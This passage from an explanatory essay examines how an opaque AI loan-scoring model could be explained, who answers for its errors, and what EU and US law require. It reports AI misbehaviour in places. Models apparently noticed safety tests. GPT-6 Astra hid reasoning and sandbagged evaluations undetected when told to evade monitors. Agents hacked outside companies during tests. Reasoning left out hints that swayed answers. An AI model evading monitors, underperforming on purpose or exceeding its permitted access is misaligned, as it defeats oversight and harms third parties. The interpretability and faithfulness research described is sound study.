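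The researchers report that the method gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does. A trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand one graph broadly, and longer to test that understanding. The lender's bank statements would probably take more time, because they are much longer than a sum.

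The imitation is imperfect. On a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The correction terms make the outputs match for the prompt under study, but the two models can still compute the same output in different ways. The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one place to another. The experiments in the fifth step are the best evidence because they change the real model. They can confirm that a feature matters, but they don't show that the researchers have found everything else that matters.

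### Do the features belong to the model?

All of this assumes that the features are the model's own. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. For Llama 3 8B, a model about the size of the lender's, two large autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but does not give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

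Some designs were more stable than others, and smaller autoencoders overlapped more. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the goal that, with unlimited data, separate training runs should find nearly the same features, apart from their order and sign. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can function well without finding reproducible features.

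Korznikov and colleagues ran a harsher test on artificial data built from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the real features, and the best found 43%, mostly the common ones.

The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions, in which they held some parts at or near random values. On a test of how easily the features could be interpreted, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found real features, though the results don't prove that ordinary autoencoders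 find none. An engineer who found an "overdraft fees" feature would need to test that feature directly.

### Words the model might use later

A newer method needs no autoencoder. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. If raising one internal number by 0.01 raises the model's score for the word "debt" by 0.02, the slope is 2. The researchers average such slopes over 1,000 prompts and over later positions in the text, which gives one table, J, for each layer. They can then translate a layer's state h into a ranked list of words:

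ranking = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the model's usual conversion from internal numbers to word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The list contains words that this internal state generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected the test. Removing the internal patterns behind those words could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. When the researchers suppressed all the patterns that the lens detects, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning.

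These interventions make the lens more convincing than a list of suggestive words alone, but Gurnee and colleagues still describe it as approximate and incomplete. It mainly finds concepts that fit in a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and it cannot detect most of the model's features. Outsiders can try it, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The lender's engineer could try it too, but her model returns a score instead of words, so she would first have to check that the original conversion to words still makes sense after fine-tuning.

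### Reading the reasoning a model writes

Many newer language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. These steps are much easier to read than a graph of features. The lender could use such a model and keep the steps with each decision. But as with the sum of 36 and 59, the written steps may not be what produced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether models acknowledge in their written reasoning the hints that influence their answers. Each of 12 models answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included some that played on the tendency to agree with a user and others that used information hidden in the question's metadata. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, and Young checked the reasoning in those runs for an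 acknowledgement.

The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged least often, at 35.5% across the models. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. Young thinks the models suppress the admission in their answers, which may be too strong a claim because a short answer leaves out most things. Either way, an applicant who saw only the answer would miss the hint.

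These percentages depend on how researchers count. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the placement and delivery of a cue also matter. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But all these tests look for an influence that the researchers planted, and in a real loan decision nobody knows in advance what the reasoning should mention.

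Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

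OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. Overall, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. However, some of OpenAI's safety measurements rely on written reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the measure of whether the model reasons about how it will be graded counts only cases where the model writes that reasoning down.

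The model's design may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does some of its reasoning outside natural language, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticized the original report for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. If other developers use it more extensively, there may be less written reasoning to read.

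### What the engineer can tell the applicant

Whichever method she uses, the engineer should start by telling the applicant about the deleted payment. After that, the answer depends on the method. (The law may require something more specific, as the section on the law explains.)

| Method | What she could truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Attribution | "Compared with our average applicant, overdraft fees and irregular income lowered your score most, according to SHAP. Another method might rank them differently." |
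| Counterfactual | "With no overdraft fees in the last three months, or with a loan of 4,000, the same model would have approved you. We may change the model before you apply again." |
| Scorecard | "You had 95 points and needed 100. One month with an overdraft fee cost you 15." |
| Internal features | "We found a pattern in the model that responds to overdraft fees, and your score rises when we suppress it. We don't know what else contributed." |
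| Written reasoning | "This is what the model wrote before it gave your score. It may have left out something that affected the result." |

The answer about internal features depends on her finding such a pattern and on the pattern passing her tests. This work could take weeks and might fail. The answer about written reasoning requires a model that writes out its reasoning. Her current model only returns a number, and asking another model to explain that number afterwards would produce a guess.

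For this applicant, the counterfactual is probably the most useful explanation available. It gives her two things she could do, and the engineer can check both by rerunning the application. It doesn't show whether the lender is right to give overdraft fees so much weight. The scorecard would make that easier to argue about because the penalty would be written down. But a different model made this decision, so the engineer can't use the scorecard to explain the refusal.

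## Who is responsible when nobody understands the whole system

The engineer has told the applicant about the deleted payment and about two changes that would have got her the loan. The applicant now wants to know who will answer for the refusal. The colleague who added the duplicate rule doesn't remember reading it. The model's maker has never heard of her. The model takes off a lot for overdraft fees, but no person chose the amount. Suppose she has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, which will cost her an extra 400 in interest. (This figure is invented, as are the others about the lender.)

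### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried that computers would make people less likely to step forward and answer for harms they were to blame for. She used Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault of their own. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

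When many people have worked on a system, those closest to an accident often did not make the important decisions. Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels. No single person in a company makes every decision about a program. Separate groups write its modules, some of which come from outside the company. The program also depends on other programs, which may be unreliable, and on hardware, whose faults can be hard to tell from faults in the code.

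A pre-trained model is one component of the lender's service, but it adds a large group of people to those who built the service. Some collected the model's training text, others designed the network, and others trained many versions and picked one. They built it for general use, and the lender used it for loans. Cooper and colleagues think the maker could bear part of the blame if it did not properly specify the model's intended uses. They also call tracing such harms an "addressable technical challenge". That seems optimistic for a fine-tuned model, because the effects of different training data blend together.

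Bugs make it harder to hold anyone responsible because programmers describe them as "natural hazards of any substantial system", and people don't usually blame anyone for a natural hazard. But once a good tool exists for catching a certain error, that error no longer seems unavoidable, and a programmer who doesn't use the tool looks careless. Machine learning has added errors that are easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%.

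The lender could use the same excuse. If its model judges 90% of applicants correctly, the lender should expect about 100 errors in every 1,000 decisions, and this applicant may be one of them. But a lender that can estimate the number of errors in advance can also prepare for them, for example by having a person review every score within 0.1 of the cutoff. Somebody chose to run the model without such a review, even if they didn't choose which applicants it would get wrong.

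The lender might also blame the computer by telling the applicant that "the system" refused her. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a bullet, which plays a part in a shooting death but intends nothing. For the same reason, Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", which directs attention away from the people who build and run them.

Explanations could make this worse. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) points out that people judge blame partly by someone's reasons, so a system that explains its decisions may attract blame that belongs to its owners. There is evidence that people blame algorithms for harm whether or not the algorithms explain themselves, but it is only a prediction that they would blame explainable ones more. Even so, the engineer would do better to write "we chose a model that lowers scores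 for overdraft fees" than "the model decided".

Ownership without liability means that a company owns and profits from software but refuses responsibility for what it does, usually in its terms of service. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how disclaimers, terms of service and design choices push accountability for AI onto other companies, users or the AI itself. This barrier can remain even if everyone knows whose software failed. (Whether such terms hold up is a matter for the next section.)

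### Where engineers think their duties end

For a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. They asked about guidelines for responsible AI, which tell engineers to consider how their systems might harm people. The engineers often felt that addressing such harms was not their responsibility, or that they lacked the power or ability to do so. Widder and Nafus link this partly to modular work, in which an engineer who builds one module can easily see its effects on people as the responsibility of those working earlier or later in the chain.

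Parnas's modules let programmers work without knowing much about each other's parts, which makes it natural to leave checks to someone else. The maker of the lender's model can reasonably say it doesn't know who will use the model. The lender's engineer can just as reasonably assume the maker tested it for bias, since the maker had the data and staff. Both may be sincere, but nobody checks how the model treats cleaners.

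Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is or how much harm it does, but they suggest why ethics checklists often disappoint. Many are written as if the person filling them in could see and control the whole system. Widder and Nafus would prefer engineers to start from their own place in the chain and consider what they owe to the people around them.

An engineer working on one part of a system can see only some of the rest, a limit that Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) call the accountability horizon. For example, a lender may know who made its model but not which broker sold data to the maker, and it has no contract that would let it ask the broker. The broker doesn't know that its data now affects loans.

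Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a firm at the end of the chain may not hear about a risk:

- A supplier knows about the risk but keeps it confidential for commercial reasons.
- A supplier has created the risk without noticing.
- The risk comes from the way two suppliers' products interact, so it appears only when somebody uses them together.

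Better disclosure would help only when a supplier knows about the risk. Reed and colleagues therefore propose that the regulated firm remain mainly responsible, but that suppliers share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the research, although the proposal would bring suppliers under more regulation.

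How much a company can find out about a model can also depend on its bargaining power. A large bank could refuse to buy a model unless the maker named its data suppliers. A small lender that downloaded one from a public website is in a much weaker position to demand this.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible, and more disclosure wouldn't change that. His argument goes roughly like this:

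1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves, and an operator who follows the instructions can predict what it will do.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
4. It can therefore cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

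He called this the responsibility gap. Society could avoid it by giving up such machines, but he did not think that was realistic. Reed and colleagues quote a similar warning from a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, about a "potential gap" between what AI decides and the regulator's ability to find a responsible person.

The argument sets too high a standard of foresight. Someone who throws bricks off a roof is to blame for the injuries even if he did not know who was below. Similarly, the engineer could not have predicted a score of 0.54 for this applicant, but she and her managers could have predicted that the model would refuse some people who would have repaid.

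Matthias's gap seems real when nobody could have foreseen even the type of harm. Before 2025, for example, a lender could hardly have known that its model might pick up a hidden preference from another model's lists of numbers. Now that researchers have published the effect, a lender who trains on such lists has less of an excuse. The gap can shrink as people learn more about how these models fail, even if nobody learns to interpret the weights.

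### Kroll on choices and records

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) thinks that people who call a system inscrutable focus too narrowly on its mechanism. Somebody chose the system for a purpose and judged it good enough, and others can examine that decision even if they can't follow the mechanism. Kroll would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the team rejected and why, and how it knows that the finished system does what it should. Outsiders can also test the system by comparing its inputs with its outputs. He draws a comparison with doctors, who can't foresee every outcome but still face punishment for falling below a standard of care, and he calls the use of inadequate technology "malpractice".

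In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. Its predictions could be accurate, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could exploit the rule by borrowing a suit. Kroll thinks reviewers should reject such a model. They could do so without reading its weights if they knew clothing was an input. This is harder for the invented lender because its model reads whole bank statements. The model could rely on something in them as irrelevant as a suit, and nobody would notice unless the reviewers thought to test for it.

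An American lawsuit over health insurance shows which records can matter. In 2023 the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that the families allege the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and never made coverage decisions.

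In March 2026 a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and information about how its AI review board works, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*. These documents could show whether managers knew about errors or expected staff to follow the tool, and nobody needs to understand the algorithm to find that out. If the tool really was just a guide, people made the decisions and can explain them.

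Kroll goes too far when he says that information about design decisions is "always available". *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) describes "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people responsible for a system don't think to record how they built and used it. The lender, for instance, has no record of the reason for its duplicate rule. Kroll could reply that missing records are themselves a failing, and he recommends scepticism about poorly documented systems that affect people significantly. That is a good answer about the lender's own records, but the lender can't make the model's maker keep better ones.

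In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) also traces responsibility through human choices, which he divides into five layers. Somebody sets the objective, the number that training raises or lowers. Somebody selects the training data, somebody decides where to use the model, and a user gives it an input. Somebody then has a duty to watch for harm and correct it. Hilbert cites a cybersecurity agent that broke into an unaffiliated company while trying to score higher in an evaluation. Its operators had switched off its safety classifiers to measure what it could do.

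This is a strong reply to the claim that there is nobody to ask, but it is weaker on how much each person should answer for. The lender's managers chose the objective and the loan files, but they did not intend to penalize cleaners, and the model's maker never thought about loans. Hilbert accepts that unpredictable behaviour can reduce a person's responsibility. He also says current law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among many people or how to prove fault inside an opaque model.

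### Lo on insiders and outsiders

Lo (2022) argues that developers of complex but readable software have a large advantage over outsiders because they have the code and the expertise to follow it. The people who train a model can't say what its weights mean any better than outsiders can. Their advantage comes from knowing how they collected the data, chose and configured the model, and specified its features. Lo thinks machine learning could be more open to criticism than ordinary software if policy made companies disclose this information.

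Lo is right about the weights, but the lender's engineer still has a large advantage over the applicant. She can see the results of old tests and rerun an application as often as she likes, as she did with the deleted payment. The applicant can do neither. The loan files also contain other people's private information, so the lender can't simply publish them. The engineer is also an outsider to the company that trained the original model.

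Lo's argument is more useful as a guide to what outsiders should request. The applicant would learn little from the model's seven billion weights, but a lot from a description of the loan files and from having an independent auditor run the model.

### Blame and compensation

Matthias and Kroll mostly discuss who is at fault. The 2026 paper *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* separates this from the question of who has to compensate the victim. It argues that the two questions need different information and that answering one doesn't settle the other.

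In the lender's case, the colleague was careless with the duplicate rule, so he is to blame for the wrong score. But the applicant would have been refused even without his mistake, so he did not cost her the 400. The lender, however, could promise to repay the extra interest paid by anyone it wrongly refuses, and it could keep that promise without finding out who made the mistake.

Some legal systems already apply strict liability to certain kinds of accident, which lets victims get compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that without such a rule, when nobody can establish blame, people will treat harms from AI as accidents and "the cost of 'bad luck' will settle on victims".

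Compensation alone can leave the problem uncorrected. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 40 people a year and pays each of them 400, for a total of 16,000, while reviewing the doubtful cases by hand would cost 25,000. It would be cheaper to keep refusing them. Blame can discourage this in a way that a predictable bill does not, and the lender could still deserve its customers' contempt after paying the required compensation. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* makes a related distinction, separating everyday praise and blame from the organized systems that institutions use to reward or punish behaviour.

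Strict liability removes only some of the difficulties that opacity creates. A rejected loan applicant no longer has to prove that someone was careless, but she may still have to show that the refusal was wrong. For that she needs a standard for a correct decision, and nobody knows whether she would have repaid the loan.

### Two cases

A real incident from 2026 raises the same questions. During a test, a model hacked another company, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its partner Irregular, an AI security company. People who hold different positions on responsibility would need different facts to judge the two cases.

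| Position | The loan refusal | The test incident |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias: no responsibility without knowledge and control | Whether the lender could have foreseen this kind of mistake | Whether Meta or Irregular could have foreseen that the model would attack an outsider |
| Kroll: judge the choices and tests | What the lender required of the model, and how it tested it | Who set the limits of the test, and who checked them before it began |
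| Lo: compare what insiders and outsiders know | How the lender and the maker chose their data and model | Which settings and logs the two companies hold, and whether the hacked company can see them |
| Blame | Who was careless, and whether that changed the decision | Who made the misconfiguration, and who should have caught it |
| Compensation | Whether the refusal was wrong, and what it cost her | Whose test it was, and what the damage cost |

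*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to consider whether a party contributed to the harm, whether it did so intentionally, whether it should have prevented the harm, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. These questions are useful for the refusal too. Nobody intended to treat the applicant unfairly. The colleague could easily have read his function, but the function did not change the decision. The model's maker may have contributed, though nobody can say how much, and its duty to prevent the harm depends partly on what it said the model was for.

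The lender is the clearest candidate. It chose the model and the cutoff, and it refused people automatically. If its tests included too few cleaners to show how the model treats them, somebody still approved the model. The lender can answer for these decisions without understanding the weights, but it would need to know more about the model to pass some of the cost on to the maker.

It could also have given the model a smaller role. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that organizations should be able to explain their decisions, and can do so even with opaque systems if the AI supports human decisions instead of largely replacing them. A loan officer who used the model to find facts in the statement, then decided for herself, could have given the applicant her own reasons, unlike an officer who only approved the model's scores.

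Meta's explanation of the test incident may be correct, and people can check it. A misconfiguration leaves evidence in settings and logs, which an investigator can read much more easily than a model's weights. But the explanation also resembles two of the patterns above. Companies have long used technical faults to excuse themselves, and the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed often placed responsibility with somebody else in the chain. Even if Irregular made the mistake, Kroll would want to know whether Meta had checked its partner's set-up or had agreed that nobody needed to.

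Reed and colleagues cite a Times report of 22 July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform. If Meta's test took place after that, neither Meta nor Irregular could easily claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable, and Matthias's responsibility gap would largely close. A misconfiguration might explain how the model reached another company, but not why it attacked. Researchers might need to look inside the model to find out why, but the hacked company can bill Meta for the cost of repairs without knowing, and leave Meta and Irregular to argue about their shares.

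## What the law requires of those who build and use opaque systems

Whatever a philosopher would say about the lender's share of the blame, it also has legal duties to the applicant. They depend on where it does business, so suppose first that it is in the European Union. (The lender and its figures are still invented.)

### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against significant decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing, and its examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone who faces such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation doesn't define that phrase. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

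The case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, referred to as CK in the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

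The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company went to court, claimed a trade secret and lost in 2019, but gave her no further information. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, decided that she had already been told enough. CK went to court again, and this time the court appointed an expert, who thought the company should hand over at least:

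- the personal data it had used for each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company had to let her understand which of her personal data it had used, and it couldn't withhold this on the grounds that the system was complicated. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different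 data. The company also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the profile that led to the refusal.

Even an accurate log of seven trillion multiplications would fail this test. The engineer's counterfactual, that the same model would have approved a loan of 4,000, would probably pass if she also listed the data the model had used. She can write that explanation without understanding any of the model's weights. But the CJEU left national courts to decide what is enough, and the words "actually applied" might be strict enough to rule out explaining the model with a simpler imitation, which Rudin objects to because it misdescribes some decisions.

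The court hearing CK's case had also asked how she could know that the information was correct. For the personal data, the CJEU pointed to a separate right in the same article to get a copy. This right might have helped the loan applicant more than any explanation. If the lender had sent her the transactions that reached the model, she could have seen that they included only one payment for a Friday when two clients had paid her.

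A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply refuse to explain. The authority or court weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that a country cannot fix this balance in advance, as Austria had done with a law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

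That procedure works well for a secret formula, because a judge's expert can read it. If the lender gave the court its model's weights, the expert would have to test the model rather than read it, and would need the preprocessing code and settings to do so. In practice, then, the duty to explain also requires good records.

### When a person makes the final decision

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid the GDPR's rule on automated decisions by having a loan officer approve every refusal.

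The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, goes further. The European Commission's official text of *Article 86* gives people affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems the right to a clear explanation from the organization that used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies whether or not a person made the final decision. For it to apply, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

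Annex III of the Act lists these high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an automatic refusal would still fall mainly under the GDPR. The revised consumer credit directive, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, also lets people ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and for a person to review it.

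Article 86 may not apply yet. The original law, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. According to its preamble, the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

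According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and a lender could argue that until those rules apply, on 2 December 2027, it has no high-risk system to explain. The EU could easily have postponed Article 86 by name, which supports the literal reading, but a court may have to decide.

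The GDPR could change too. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 as part of a package that also includes amendments to the GDPR (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Those amendments had not become law when the Omnibus took effect.

### Refusal notices in the United States

If the lender were American, it would have to give reasons for every refusal, whether a person or software made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give applicants a right to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

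The notice can still be short. The official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The invented figures below show how much this choice can matter.

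| Factor | This applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fees | 5 points | 12 points | 10 points |
| Income | 20 points | 22 points | 28 points |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 7 points behind on overdraft fees and 2 behind on income, so overdraft fees are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points behind on overdraft fees and 8 behind on income, so income is the main reason. A lender with dozens of factors could lawfully send her either of two quite different lists of reasons. The invented lender's model doesn't assign points, so the engineer would need an attribution method such as SHAP to produce them.

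The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, used to give lenders specific guidance about such models. In May 2022 the CFPB (2022) announced that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they relied on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it. Lenders had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) dealt with the agency's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. Lenders were not supposed to tick the closest item if the real reason was something else.

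The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents, and Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn in April 2026. The withdrawal did not remove the duty, which comes from the statute and Regulation B. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) notes that the withdrawn documents never had the force of law. The National Consumer Law Center observes that the CFPB did not question the content of any of them in its notice. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

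In practice, the change may be in enforcement. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. An applicant can still sue a lender that gives her false or vague reasons, but she would have to notice that they were false.

Of the duties in this section, the American notice comes closest to requiring an understanding of the model. The lender has to know which inputs lowered the score most, and the engineer couldn't determine that from her two successful counterfactuals. But she wouldn't need to know how the weights produced the effect.

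### What suppliers have to pass on

How well the lender can explain its decisions depends partly on what its suppliers tell it. Under the AI Act, the lender is the "provider" of its loan service because it built the service and put it into use under its own name. A provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation and logs, manage risks and test for accuracy. It must also design the system so that users can interpret the output. That last duty could make a completely unexplained score hard to justify, but it doesn't require anyone to trace the weights.

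Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm can also become a provider by changing the purpose of someone else's AI system so that a system that wasn't high-risk becomes high-risk. For example, a bank would become a provider if it turned a rented general-purpose chatbot into a loan screener. The original provider must then cooperate, and since the Omnibus amended the article, this explicitly includes providing documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company could add that statement to its terms and continue to sell the same product.

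Article 25 requires suppliers of components, including models, to have a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the maintainers of the date library don't have to sign such an agreement. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

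Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends partly on how much computing went into it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with seven billion weights would therefore pass the threshold at

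10²³ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹² tokens,

or 2.4 trillion. Many recent models of this size have trained on more than that, so the maker of the lender's model is probably covered. The lender's own fine-tuning took about 10¹⁸ operations if each of its 8,000 files contained 1,000 tokens and the model went through them three times. That is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and far too little to make the lender a provider of a general-purpose model as well.

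The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what makers of general-purpose models owe to others. They must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

The first two duties do not apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and information on its use are public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. So if the lender downloaded an open model, the model's maker may not owe it the documentation, even though nobody can read the weights. The lender can still consult the summary of the training content. The official template for this summary covers data generated by other AI models, which would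 help an engineer worried about inherited preferences.

The two articles are hard for a small firm to reconcile. Article 53 exempts the maker of an open model from documenting it for the lender, while Article 25 still calls for a written agreement between the two. The lender has only downloaded the model and accepted a licence, and the Act does not make clear what it should do if the maker doesn't reply to its requests. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, can publish voluntary template terms for such contracts, but they won't give the lender more bargaining power.

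These duties are about records and cooperation. The maker can meet them without knowing why its model behaves as it does, as long as it reports what it does know.

### Duties for third-party code

For libraries, the more important law is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of software and connected devices that companies put on the market. Manufacturers must take due care that third-party components, including free ones written by volunteers, don't make their products less secure. If a manufacturer discovers a vulnerability in a library, it must tell the library's maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials.

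That list only has to cover top-level dependencies. The loan service's list would have to include the date library but could omit the time-zone library that the date library depends on. During an attack like the one on LiteLLM, a firm that listed only what the law requires might not learn from its list that it had installed the compromised package indirectly.

The lender is probably outside the Act because it runs its service and doesn't sell the software, but a company that sold loan-screening software to lenders would be covered. Volunteers who publish a library outside any commercial activity don't have a manufacturer's duties, so the job of checking their code falls to the companies that profit from it. These duties to check and keep records concern security, so a new default that turned April into March would not necessarily breach any of them.

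The Omnibus also confirms that if a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53 duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
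| 2 August 2027 | Article 53 duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for Annex III systems, including credit assessment |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

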